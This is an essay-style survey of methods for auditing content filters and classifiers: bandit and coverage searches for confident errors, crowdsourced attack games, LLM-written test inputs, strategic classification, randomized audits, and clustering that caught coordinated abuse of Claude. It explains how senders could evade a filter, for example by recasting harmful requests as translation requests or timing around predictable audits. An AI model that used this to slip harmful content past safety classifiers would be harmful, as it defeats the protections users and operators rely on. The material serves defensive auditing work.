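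A classifier can be confident in nearly all its answers, including thousands of wrong ones. In *Lev-3B*, Betthauser, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to spot abnormal sessions in computer logs. They tested it on 115,013 sessions from HDFS, a file-storage system whose logs they had left out of the training data. On 98% of the sessions, the model gave its answer a probability of at least 90%. In these confident answers, it called 2,105 abnormal sessions normal and 84 normal sessions abnormal. Reviewing only the roughly 2,000 sessions below 90% confidence would have missed all of these errors.

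Recalibrating the model hardly helped. Betthauser and colleagues divided its raw outputs by a constant, chosen on separate data to make the probabilities as accurate as possible. Confident false alarms fell from 84 to 1, but 1,912 confident misses remained. Dividing by a constant makes all the probabilities less extreme (or more so) without changing their order, so an abnormal session that ranked below thousands of normal ones still ranks below them.

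### A search that treats regions as slot machines

Lakkaraju and colleagues search for confident errors among inputs that the operator already has. They treat the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to balance trying new machines against playing the one that has paid best so far.

In the search, each region is an arm of the bandit, and labelling a random input from it is a pull. The reward is 1 if the input is a confident error and 0 if it is not, minus a charge of up to 0.2 for the labelling effort. The algorithm works as follows:

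1. Label one input from every region.
2. Give each region a priority, equal to its average reward + √(2 ln N / n). Here n is the number of labels in the region and N is the number in all regions.
3. Label a random input from the region with the highest priority, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large where there are few labels, so a region that happened to yield no errors at first can still be sampled again.

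Regions differ from slot machines in that they run out. Each error the search finds is one fewer left to find, so early results may overstate what remains. The algorithm therefore discounts old results:

weight of a result = inputs left in the region now / inputs left just after that result

In a region of 100 inputs, after 50 draws, the first result has weight 50/99, or about half. If the search has not drawn from a region since a result came in, that result keeps its full weight, because nothing there has changed. The average reward and the counts n and N all use these weights. Other bandit methods for changing rewards discount old results at a fixed rate that someone has to choose, but this formula needs no such setting.

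Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the search on inputs that a classifier had put in one chosen class with confidence above 0.65, and let the search label 20% of them. They measured regret, the reward a search loses by not always drawing from the region with the highest expected reward. Their algorithm had the lowest regret of the bandit methods on three of the four datasets. On Amazon reviews, a method with a fixed discount had slightly lower regret at one of the three discount rates they tried. On pictures of cats and dogs, the search often drew from the region of white chihuahuas until none were left. It seldom drew from the region of white cats, where the classifier made few confident errors.

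The complete method, with its rule-based regions, also beat random sampling and reviewing the inputs the classifier was least confident about. It even beat two methods that used the training data to pick the inputs least like it.

### Rewarding new errors more than repeats

Bansal and Weld object that this search tends to find the same error repeatedly. Every confident error earns the same reward, so the best strategy is to keep searching where errors are densest. They show the first five errors that an ideal bandit would find with a classifier trained without any black cats, and most are pictures of tabby cats near a cage. An auditor learns less from fifty examples like these than from five examples each of ten different faults.

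They propose to reward coverage instead. A discovered error "covers" the inputs that resemble it, since the auditor now has a reason to doubt the classifier on those too:

coverage = Σ (confidence in input x) × (similarity of x to the nearest error found)

The sum runs over all the inputs in the search. Similarity is e^(−d/σ), where d is the distance between two inputs and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

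Suppose the classifier is 90% confident about each of 100 inputs in region A and 40 inputs in region B. For simplicity, assume that two different inputs have a similarity of 0.8 if they are in the same region and 0 otherwise. Each input has a similarity of 1 to itself.

| Error found | Bandit's reward, before labelling costs | Coverage added |
|---|---|---|
| First in A | 1 | 0.9 × (1 + 99 × 0.8) = 72.2 |
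| Second in A | 1 | 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2 |
| First in B, after A | 1 | 0.9 × (1 + 39 × 0.8) = 29.0 |

The second error in A adds almost nothing, because the first already covers its neighbours. The first error in B adds less than the first in A only because B is smaller. With real data, a second error at the far edge of A would add more than 0.2 and would also show how far the blind spot extends.

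Finding the set of inputs with the best coverage is intractable, so Bansal and Weld use a greedy algorithm. For each unlabelled input, it multiplies the estimated probability that the input is an error by the coverage that the error would add. It asks for a label on the input with the highest product, then updates the probabilities. The first estimates come from the classifier's confidence. Each later estimate combines the first one with the results from the input's cluster:

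new estimate = (λ × first estimate + errors found in the cluster) / (λ + labels in the cluster)

With λ set to 5, for instance, a first estimate of 20% rises to 33% after ten labels and four errors.

On the same four kinds of data as the bandit study, the greedy search achieved 24% to 46% more coverage than the bandit. The comparison favours the greedy search, because the bandit does not try to maximize coverage. Bansal and Weld also compared it with a greedy search that is given the location of every error from the start. Because coverage has diminishing returns, that informed search is certain to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage. The real search has no such guarantee, because the inputs it selects may not be errors. It averaged 60.9% of the informed search's coverage, ranging from 48% on the pictures to 74% on the Amazon reviews.

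### Errors that the confidence score already predicts

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, raise a more basic objection. A classifier that is 70% confident should be wrong 30% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.65, a search can collect a long list of "unknown unknowns" and show only that the scores are accurate. They argue that the target should be overconfidence, and measure it by comparing the errors found with the errors expected:

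ratio = errors found / Σ (1 − confidence)

The sum runs over the labelled inputs. Suppose an auditor labels 100 inputs on which the classifier was 70% confident and finds 30 errors. The classifier's confidence implied 30 errors, so the ratio is 1. If another auditor labels 100 inputs on which it was 98% confident and finds ten errors, the ratio is 5, because only two were expected. The second result is better evidence of a fault, even though it includes fewer errors.

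*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) tested two decision models, Jev and Laya, on sorting questions by type, and its results show why the expected number of errors matters. Among answers given with a confidence of at least 0.8, Jev got 13 of 169 wrong and Laya got 65 of 127 wrong. If these confidences are probabilities, at most a fifth of the answers should be wrong, or about 34 for Jev and 25 for Laya. Jev may therefore have made no more confident errors than its scores imply, while Laya made over two and a half times the expected maximum.

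Maurer and Bennette designed a search with this target. It scores each error as ln(1 / (1 − confidence)), which is 1.0 at 65% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. It also subtracts a penalty for the average distance from an input to the nearest error found, which encourages the search to spread out. On the two datasets where the classifiers were most overconfident at high scores, this search typically had the highest ratio. For the pictures, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit. On the other two datasets, all the methods did about equally well, including reading the least confident inputs above the cut-off.

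Maurer and Bennette also reran the coverage search and found that this simple reading order achieved more coverage than the search did on all four datasets, whereas Bansal and Weld had found the opposite. The studies used different sample sizes and, for the pictures, different classifiers, which may explain the disagreement. Maurer and Bennette attribute the search's weaker result to its formula, which counts the confidence of the inputs around an error but ignores the confidence of the error itself. Many easy errors just above the cut-off can then add up to a high total. Rewarding variety still seems right, but there is only weak evidence that this search achieves it.

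A fixed cut-off may also have made a newer method look better than it is. In *FALCON-Discover*, Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) rank a classifier's predictions for review by combining its confidence, the support from similar training data, and the stability of the prediction under small changes to the input. They count an error as confident if the classifier's confidence in its answer was at least 90%. On three of seven datasets, reviewing the top 20% of the ranking caught 67% to 74% of the confident errors, compared with 11% to 31% for the best older method. On two other datasets, an older method caught more.

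However, on those three datasets a version that used only the confidence score caught 80% on average, while the full version caught 72%. The score-only version can only pick out a range of scores, most likely the range just above 90%, where errors that count as confident are probably most common. The results show that a modest amount of reading can catch many errors of this kind, but not that the errors share a recognizable theme.

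An auditor of a content filter also shouldn't rely on the ratio alone, because it shows whether the scores are wrong but doesn't show whether harm gets through. The miss rate does. Suppose the invented filter gave every translation request a 3% probability of being harmful. Its scores would be right for the region as a whole, with 1,500 errors expected and 1,500 found, a ratio of 1, but it would miss every harmful translation request. If it gave each request a probability of 0.1% instead, it would miss the same 1,500 requests, but the expected number of errors would be 50 and the ratio 30.

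### When the confident answer is "harmless"

These bandit and coverage studies all searched among confident positives, where an error is a false alarm. The algorithms work the same way on inputs that the classifier confidently called harmless, but the numbers are very different. The following table treats all the invented filter's decisions as confident.

| | Alerts | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to search | 13,500 | 986,500 |
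| Errors among them | 5,500 | 2,000 |
| Errors per 1,000 random labels | 407 | 2 |
| Labels in a 20% budget | 2,700 | 197,300 |

A labelling budget of 20% is practical for alerts but not for everything else. The bandit's bonus is also far too large for rare errors. After 10,000 labels in total, a region with 1,000 of them has a bonus of √(2 × 9.2 / 1,000), or about 0.14. Ignoring labelling costs, the average reward is 0.03 for translation requests and close to zero elsewhere. The bonus is much larger than this difference, so the search would spread its labels almost evenly over the regions. A region would need more than 20,000 labels before its bonus fell to 0.03.

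One remedy is to have a language model read the inputs first and let the bandit choose only among those that the model marks as harmful. If the model has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, the regions look like this:

| Region | Inputs without an alert | Marked by the model | Really harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation requests | 50,000 | 1,835 | 1,350 | 74% |
| Threats and insults | 191,400 | 2,270 | 360 | 16% |
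| Everything else | 649,100 | 6,580 | 90 | 1% |
| Job applications | 96,000 | 960 | 0 | 0% |

The rewards now differ so much that a few hundred human labels would be enough for the bandit to concentrate on translation requests. The auditor should still use part of the labeling budget on random inputs that neither system flagged, in case the model shares the filter's weakness.

The coverage search needs a different change because it takes its first estimates from the classifier's confidence. It would start by treating a harmful translation with a score of 0.001 as almost certainly harmless. Bansal and Weld also tried giving every input the same first estimate, but that did worse on their datasets. A better option for an auditor with a stratified sample is to set each region's first estimate from the miss rate in that sample.

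None of this justifies going back to searching alerts. In the HDFS logs, 96% of the confident errors were misses, which a search of confident alarms would not have found.

### Paying people to beat the classifier

Searching the logs can still require a lot of reading. Attenberg and colleagues estimate how much for hate speech on web pages. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier is right 95% of the time on pages with and without it, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one miss, and would come across about 1,000 false alarms on the way.

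Their alternative, Beat the Machine, pays people to go out and find pages that the classifier gets wrong. The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and separate trusted reviewers judged what they submitted. It took several attempts to get the incentives right:

- The first version paid one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each confirmed error. Workers had to wait between a few minutes and a few hours for a verdict, so they could not tell whether they were doing well.
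- The second version showed the classifier's decision immediately. Workers then sent mainly harmless pages that had set off the classifier, because these were much easier to find than missed hate speech. Some submitted random pages and always insisted that the classifier was wrong.
- The third version made misses and false alarms separate tasks. The system could then reject a supposed miss at once if the classifier had clearly flagged it.
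- The final version tied the payment to the classifier's confidence. An error at close to 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and less confident errors earned less. A page that the classifier got right but was unsure about earned a small bonus.

Attenberg and colleagues compared the final version with a stratified sample that took equal numbers of pages from equal bands of the classifier's score. For hate speech, the classifier misclassified 27% of the workers' submissions and 9% of the stratified sample. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors that workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had classified as harmless with 100% confidence. Most errors in the stratified sample were close to the threshold.

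A new model trained on some of the errors the workers found could tell misses from false alarms among the rest, so these errors followed patterns and were not just oddities. But that model did poorly on the errors from the stratified sample, and a model trained on the sample's errors did poorly on the workers'. The two methods evidently reach different parts of the input space, so an auditor with enough money should use both.

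The percentages somewhat understate the effort the game takes. Workers could see the classifier's decision before submitting, so the 27% leaves out the pages they tried and dropped. Finding a page also takes longer than labelling one. And because workers chose the pages, the result can't be used to estimate the classifier's miss rate on the web. The game still works very well for finding kinds of failure. Hate speech on the web includes hatred of dwarves and of data miners, and few auditors would think to make a region for either.

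### Contradicting a rule, and a public challenge

Workers in *Beat the Machine* had no hints about where the classifier might fail. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) gives workers a hint by first learning short rules that approximate the classifier's confident decisions. For film reviews, a rule might be that a text with "best" but not "bad" is positive. A worker then sees a review that fits the rule. If the review is negative, the worker reports it as an error. Otherwise, the worker edits it until it is negative but still fits the rule, or gives up if that seems impossible. For example, "the best part was leaving early" is a complaint that fits the rule.

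Vandenhof and Law tested the method on film reviews, food reviews and text messages. After subtracting the cost of the workers' actions, it scored 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% higher than Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit. Both the errors already in the data and the ones workers wrote contributed substantially. A bandit chose which rule to show next, but choosing at random worked about as well. Leaving out the rules made the results much worse on the food reviews and text messages. It made little difference on the film reviews, probably because the rules there had a precision of only 61%.

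The classifiers in this test were simple word-count models, and the researchers had deliberately created gaps in their training data. Modern filters are harder to summarize in rules and harder to fool with one word. The idea still suits rare harms well, because an auditor can test a blind spot without first finding a harmful example in the logs. For example, if the rule is that messages containing "translate" are harmless, a worker can turn an ordinary translation request into a harmful one in a minute.

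*Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) describes a similar public competition that Google ran, called CATS4ML. Participants searched a large public collection of photographs for images that models would mislabel, using 24 chosen labels such as the names of objects. They submitted image-label pairs and earned points when human raters disagreed with the average score of several models. The organizers required real, unaltered photographs because they wanted failures that could happen in everyday use.

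*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* reports that the competition drew 13,000 submissions, which the organizers used to produce a list of failure modes and a new test set. Averaging scores over several models favours errors that many models share. That suits a public test set, but an operator who wants to find faults specific to one filter should score submissions against that filter alone.

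### Regions with too little data to judge

An auditor can also look for regions where errors are likely because the classifier had few training examples to learn from. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, call an input covered if at least k training examples lie within a distance ρ of it. With two attributes, such as age and income, a point is uncovered if it lies inside fewer than k of the circles of radius ρ drawn around the training examples. The operator can map the uncovered regions in advance and attach a warning whenever the classifier receives an input from one.

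One example is a model trained on criminal records that was right more than 75% of the time overall but did worse than random guessing for Hispanic women, who were too few in the training data. An ordinary confidence score may not reveal such errors. In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026), classifiers received images from categories absent from their training data. Depending on the dataset, they gave 28% to 50% of these images a confidence above 0.90. They assigned most images from each unfamiliar category to one or a few known classes, so an auditor who clusters the images assigned to each class may find the unfamiliar category as a separate group.

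A lack of training data in a region is only a hint that the classifier makes errors there. Asudeh and colleagues note that it may still do well, particularly far from the boundary between classes. In the bandit experiments, reading the inputs least like the training data was less effective than following the errors. Distance also becomes harder to work with as the number of attributes grows. The exact method is practical for only a few attributes. In theory, the computation needed for the approximate version grows exponentially with the number of attributes, although it needed far fewer samples in tests. For text embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, counting the training examples near each logged input is simpler than mapping the whole space.

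Most operators of a commercial filter cannot see its training data, but they can apply the same definition to their own labels. If k is 100, an input is covered when the auditor has labelled at least 100 inputs close to it. The rule of three can guide the choice of k. A coverage map should show areas below this minimum in a separate colour, marked "not judged". Otherwise, readers will mistake unexamined areas for clean ones.

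### Writing test inputs with language models

Where the logs contain too few examples, a language model can write some. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, start from known confident errors. The language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, first proposes a reason for an error, for instance that a film review classifier may misclassify reviews that use unusual words, such as "dejected" in place of "sad". It then proposes a different reason on the same topic, which may point to a blind spot that nobody has seen. Finally, it writes new examples for each reason.

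The evidence for these guesses is indirect. Lippmann and colleagues added the new examples to the training data of two classifiers and counted the remaining confident errors on test data, most of which came from deliberately altered texts. The number fell by 23% on average, compared with 8% when they added the known errors with correct labels, so the new examples probably covered failures beyond the known ones. Examples written by people reduced the errors by 22%, but cost $1,072, compared with $46 for the model's examples. People did better on one of the three tasks and worse on another, which some of them had misunderstood. They also had some insights that the model lacked. For example, one participant realized that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference.

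A more systematic approach is to list the features that a message can have and test combinations of them. *STELLAR* (2026) describes texts by their content, their style, and alterations such as typing errors. Just six features with eight values each give 262,144 combinations, which would take 15 days to test at five seconds each. STELLAR therefore uses an evolutionary search, which keeps the combinations that come closest to causing a failure and varies them. A follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), also steers the search towards more varied tests. In both, a language model turns each combination into a message.

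These tools test chatbots and similar applications, using another language model to judge whether each response is acceptable. Testing a filter is easier in one respect, because the writer of each message decides in advance whether it should be harmful. The filter's score then shows how close the filter came to missing each message. The features could be the attributes that define the map's regions, so that the auditor can request messages for the regions with too few labels.

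Two recent projects have used language models to add examples to categories that had few, though for training rather than testing. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes 33,100 documents that GPT-4 wrote to cover 51 subcategories. The researchers added 6,400 difficult ones, of which 3,000 were dangerous documents that looked safe. An auditor looking for misses needs documents of this last kind. Betthauser and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 one or two real records of a rare type and asked for new ones with the same format but different content. They checked in a second pass that each was plausible and discarded near-duplicates, and both precautions would be useful in an audit too.

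Model-written messages may differ from real ones in ways that affect the classifier, and recall can depend on which model wrote them, as it did in Tuzhykov's test. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which generates messages to test chatbots, screens them by having a model pick out the message least likely to come from a person. The auditor can reduce the problem further by having several models write the messages and giving each model real messages from the region as examples of style.

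A language model also tends to write familiar kinds of failures, so the filter's success on its messages is weak evidence that a region is safe. A failure is more informative because it shows that the filter can miss such messages, but it doesn't show that anyone sends them. To find out, the auditor can embed the missed message, retrieve the few hundred logged inputs closest to it, and have people label them. If several are harmful inputs that raised no alert, the auditor has a new region to describe and test on fresh labels. If none are, the auditor can still use the message to test the next version of the filter.

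## When people adapt to the classifier

A coverage map describes the traffic that the auditor sampled. If people who send harmful inputs notice which kinds the classifier misses, they may send more of those. If they do, the map's recall for each region may still be right, but its overall recall will be out of date.

### How recall can fall while the classifier stays the same

Overall recall is a weighted average of the recall in each region:

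overall recall = Σ (share of all harmful inputs that are in region r) × (recall in region r)

Overall recall depends on the classifier's recall in each region and on the share of harmful messages that falls there, which the senders determine. For the invented filter, overall recall is 0.80 × 95% + 0.15 × 0% + 0.05 × 80% = 80%. If half of the harmful messages among threats and insults started to arrive as translation requests, and the filter missed them like the others there, overall recall would fall to 0.40 × 95% + 0.55 × 0% + 0.05 × 80% = 42%.

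| Region | Recall | Harmful before | Missed before | Harmful after | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats and insults | 95% | 8,000 | 400 | 4,000 | 200 |
| Translation requests | 0% | 1,500 | 1,500 | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Everything else | 80% | 500 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| All messages | 80% before, 42% after | 10,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 5,800 |

Recall falls from 80% to 42%, although the filter is unchanged and there is no more harm than before. The number of alerts drops from 13,500 to 9,700, so an operator who watches only alerts might well conclude that abuse is declining. If all 8,000 moved, recall would be 4%.

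Traffic also changes for ordinary reasons, such as a holiday or a news story. Those changes may raise or lower recall, whereas adaptation tends to lower it. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out in *Adversarial Classification* that methods for handling ordinary drift account for data changing over time, but not in response to the classifier.

### Evidence from payment fraud

Since 2020, European rules have required strong customer authentication, usually two separate proofs of identity, for many electronic payments. This is a security check and not a classifier, but fraudsters have the same reason to look for payments it doesn't protect as they would to look for a classifier's blind spots.

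A 2025 joint report by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) found that the check still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, especially on cards. New kinds of fraud often target payments that are exempt from the check, or trick customers into approving the payment themselves. In the second case the payment passes the check because the right person is making it. Customers bore about 85% of fraud losses on credit transfers in 2024, mainly because of such scams.

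The overall fraud rate would not have shown much of this. It stayed at around 0.002% of the value of all transactions, while total losses rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. The rate for cards alone was 0.033%, according to the full report on the ECB website. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require the check.

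These figures fit the idea that fraud moves to where the defences are weaker, but they don't show how much of it moved, because payments to distant recipients may have been riskier all along. Comparing protected and unprotected payments can also mislead. Payment Expert (2025), a trade publication, notes that fraud rates on credit transfers can be higher for authenticated payments, probably because providers apply authentication more consistently to risky or high-value ones.

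### The worst region within reach

Not every sender will move, because moving has a cost. The message may lose some of its effect in its new form, or take more work to write. Dalvi and colleagues assume that a sender changes a message only if the change costs less than the sender gains by getting it through. When detection is uncertain, the same reasoning says that a sender moves from one region to another if

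value of getting through × (recall here − recall there) > cost of moving

Suppose a threat is worth 10 units to its sender if it gets through. On average, moving it to translation requests gains 10 × (0.95 − 0) = 9.5 units, and moving it to "everything else" gains 10 × (0.95 − 0.80) = 1.5. If either move takes effort worth 3 units to the sender, only the move to translation requests is worthwhile.

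If every sender knew the filter's recall in each region and could easily rewrite a harmful input to fall in any of them, all harmful inputs would end up in the region with the lowest recall, and the filter's overall recall would equal the recall there. Recall on real traffic lies somewhere between this minimum and the average over past traffic, because many senders don't know or care what the filter does. The auditor should therefore look at both numbers and judge which weak regions a sender could reach with a message that still serves its purpose.

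This changes the order of repairs. Suppose that 50 of the 100 harmful messages the filter misses in "everything else" concern one narrow topic, on which it never fires. The team has time for one of two repairs:

| Repair | Extra messages caught in past traffic | Extra caught if 1,000 threats move to the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Raise recall on threats and insults from 95% to 96% | 80 | 70 |
| Catch everything on the narrow topic | 50 | 1,050 |

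The second repair protects against a much larger loss and is worth making while the topic still gets little traffic, even though the first looks better on past traffic. Ranking regions by expected misses, which is sensible when traffic is stable, would put this blind spot near the bottom.

The auditor still has to confirm a blind spot with new labels before giving it priority. Repairing the worst region also raises the minimum catch rate only to that of the next worst. For example, if the filter caught 95% of harmful translation requests, the weakest region with any harm would be "everything else", at 80%. Within that region, the filter would still catch 0% of harmful requests on the narrow topic.

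### Classifiers built for senders who respond

Researchers have studied the problem as a game in which one side chooses a classifier and the other side reacts. In Dalvi and colleagues' version, an adversary tries to get spam past a filter and can alter spam but not legitimate email. Each change carries a penalty, and the adversary looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that gets a message through. The model assumes that both sides know each other's penalties and gains, that the adversary knows the filter exactly but thinks it is an ordinary one, and that nobody has tampered with the training data.

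The filter's best reply is to ask where each message could have come from. For a message x′, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the adversary would have turned into x′:

P(x′ | spam, after changes) = Σ P(x | spam)

The sum covers every original x that the adversary would change into x′, plus x′ itself if the adversary would have left it alone. An innocent-looking message therefore becomes suspicious if the adversary could easily have produced it from many different originals.

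Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters against a simulated adversary, using 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the adversary adapted and all 481 afterward. A filter designed for this adaptation missed 93 and raised no false alarms. When the adversary had fewer changes to choose from, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the filter designed for adaptation missed 164. The recovery in the first test is probably the best case, because the filter was designed with exact knowledge of how the adversary would behave.

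They also simulated the two sides responding to each other over many rounds. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels, because changes that had stopped working in one round became effective again later. An auditor should therefore keep sampling a blind spot after it has been repaired.

In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues consider a classifier that is public from the start. Anyone, harmless or not, may change their input from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Being accepted is worth +1 and being rejected −1, so people change their input only if the cost is below 2. The designer knows the cost function and wants each decision to be correct for the person's original input.

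Their main result covers separable costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

This means, roughly, that each state takes a certain amount of effort to reach, and a person who changes state makes up the difference. In that case, an efficient algorithm can provably get as close as anyone likes to the lowest possible error. The classifier it produces ignores everything people can change without effort, uses only the effort level of the final state, and raises the threshold by the amount of effort people are willing to make.

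Their example is a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success. With invented numbers, suppose the school wants to admit children from homes with at least 50 books, and families would buy up to 20 more to get a place. The school should ask for 70. Families that start with fewer than 50 won't buy enough to qualify, and those with 50 or more will buy any they lack. The school admits the right children, but a family with 55 books has to buy 15 that it doesn't need. In content moderation, the equivalent would be harmless users who have to reword their messages.

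With other kinds of cost, Hardt and colleagues prove that coming close to the best classifier is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve. No efficient algorithm can find these in general unless P and PLS, two classes of problems that computer scientists believe to be different, are the same.

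Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They estimated what a spammer would lose by changing a review. For example, a review meant to deliver contact details is worth less to the spammer without them. The method beat a standard classifier even when people changed their reviews only a little and these estimates were partly wrong. The researchers simulated the spammers' reactions, so the test shows that the method tolerates errors in the estimates, but not that real spammers behave this way.

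An auditor doesn't need to solve any of these games to use the idea that some features are harder for senders to change than others. Regions defined by features that are hard to change, such as the purpose of the message, are likely to keep their shares of harmful inputs. Regions defined by features that are easy to change, such as the form of the request, show where harmful inputs could move next. A map that divides inputs by both purpose and form would show whether the filter catches the same purpose in every form.

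### Inspections that senders cannot predict

Senders can also adapt to the auditor's labelling. If reviewers always read the same regions on the same days, senders who learn the pattern can avoid review. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) work out how to spread inspections when an adversary knows the plan.

In their model, a defender can inspect one of n targets and an adversary attacks one. The defender announces the probability pᵢ of inspecting each target and a fine x for anyone caught. The adversary's expected payoff from attacking target i is

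pᵢ × (gain if inspected − x) + (1 − pᵢ) × (gain if not inspected)

The adversary picks the target with the highest payoff. The defender anticipates this when choosing the probabilities and the fine. A high fine also hurts the defender, for example by creating a climate of fear among employees. Fines make the problem non-convex, which rules out the usual methods, but Blocki and colleagues prove that an algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best plan in a reasonable time.

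They also show that, apart from some special cases, the best plan makes every target that the defender sometimes inspects equally attractive to the adversary, and the defender ignores any target less attractive than these. Suppose three targets would bring an undetected adversary 10, 6 and 1 units, an inspected one brings nothing, and the fine is 2. The defender should inspect the first with probability 60% and the second with probability 40%. The adversary then expects 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 units from the first and 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.8 from the second. The defender never needs to inspect the third, because it brings at most 1.

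An auditor shouldn't copy that last step, because the plan is safe only if the defender knows what each target is worth to the adversary. The regions that matter most in an audit are often those whose value nobody has recognized. Also, in the model an inspection always detects an attack, whereas a reviewer who reads 100 messages from a region may miss harmful ones among them and won't see the region's other messages.

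Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows several inspectors who can each check only certain targets, like reviewers who read different languages. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies for a classifier that is already fixed, which is the situation auditors usually face. It leaves unreliable or partial checks for future research.

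There is good field evidence that unpredictability matters, though it comes from fish markets. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, studied Chile's ban on selling hake each September, when the fish reproduce. The government inspected 83 groups of market sellers, 39 on a regular schedule and 44 on an irregular one, and left 23 uninspected. The researchers sent shoppers to ask for hake, without telling the sellers or the inspectors.

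| Inspections | Change in stalls selling hake, compared with no intervention |
|---|---|
| Irregular schedule | −19 points |
| Regular schedule | −6 points (not significant) |
| Lower frequency | −16 points |
| Higher frequency | −7 points (not significant) |

The difference between the irregular and regular schedules is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.036). Sellers learned the regular schedule and moved their sales to other days and markets. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also argue that frequent inspections backfired because sellers learned more from each visit about what inspectors overlooked. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, since the difference between frequent and infrequent inspections could easily be chance (p = 0.28).

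The shoppers were essential to the result. In markets that had inspections but no publicity campaign, the share of stalls openly displaying fresh hake fell by 18 points. When the researchers included hidden and frozen fish, the fall was 13 points and no longer statistically significant. Counting only the openly displayed fish would have overstated the success of the inspections, just as counting only a filter's alerts overstates its success.

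Online senders usually can't see which messages an auditor labels, so a regular schedule probably reveals less than it did in the markets. But they do notice blocked messages and closed accounts. If audits lead to blocks or closures, the auditor should draw the sample at random, vary the timing, and avoid a fixed list of regions.

### Noticing a shift early

Labeling a minimum number of random messages from every region at each audit gives the most direct warning. In the example, translation requests grow from 50,000 to 54,000 and the share that is harmful rises from 3% to 10%. A sample of 100 would contain about ten harmful messages instead of three. If the auditor investigates whenever a sample contains at least seven harmful messages, the shift would trigger an investigation about 90% of the time. Without a shift, chance would trigger one about 3% of the time. With 50 regions like this,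 one or two would give a false warning at each audit, and a second sample would clear most of them.

A uniform sample of 1,000 messages would be far less sensitive to this shift. It would include about 50 translation requests, with one or two harmful ones before the shift and five or six after it. Favoring messages with high risk scores is worse, because senders who adapt move to regions where the classifier gives low scores, so the sample becomes less likely to include their messages as they adapt.

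Counts that need no labels can also help. In the example, alerts on threats and insults fall by 44%, from 8,600 to 4,800. If nobody has updated the model or changed the threshold, the operator should ask whether the harm stopped or moved elsewhere. The growth in translation requests is harder to notice because it is only 8%, which could be normal variation. The same 4,000 extra messages would triple the traffic in a region of 2,000. Growth rates are therefore most useful for small regions, and labels for large ones. Clio lets analysts colour its map by each cluster's growth rate.

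New kinds of input are easy to overlook on a map with fixed regions, because the software assigns each one to the nearest existing region. The auditor should recluster recent traffic from time to time and track how many inputs lie far from every existing cluster's centre. A product launch is a good time to recluster. After Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer in October 2024, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used the new feature. Anthropic's safety team used the results to refine its safeguards and act against accounts that broke the rules.

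Most growth in a region has an innocent cause, such as a new feature or a news story. A region that grows should get more labels, and any response should be based on those labels.

### Accounts that look harmless one message at a time

Some abuse doesn't show up in any single input. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, found that they were automated and working together, which the rules forbid, and removed them.

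A coverage map built on individual messages would have shown this cluster as safe. Labellers would have correctly judged each conversation harmless, so prevalence would have been zero and recall undefined. More labels of this kind would not have helped. To find such cases, the auditor has to label groups of accounts instead of messages, and look at how many accounts a cluster contains, how similar their requests are, and how quickly the cluster has grown.

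Clio found two other networks, but their abuse was not hidden in the same way. In one, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play, which Anthropic's policy prohibits even in a single conversation. Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for one such violation, but it removed these because they were coordinated. In the other, unusual traffic from several accounts led staff to people reselling access to Claude without permission.

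Clustering by meaning mattered here because simpler tools that compare exact text would have missed several of these networks. But similar requests from many accounts don't prove abuse, since a class of students with the same homework would also produce a cluster like this. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a cluster alone, and authorized staff review the conversations first.

The three cases show that the method can find coordinated abuse, but nobody knows how many networks it missed. The warning that Clio cannot prove a harmful pattern is absent applies especially here because adversaries may act to avoid detection, as Tamkin and colleagues note. This limit is more serious than a small sample. The rule of three puts an upper bound on how much harm a clean random sample could have missed, as long as the labeller recognizes the harm, but no such bound is available for harm that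 appears only when someone compares the right accounts.

### Who should see the map

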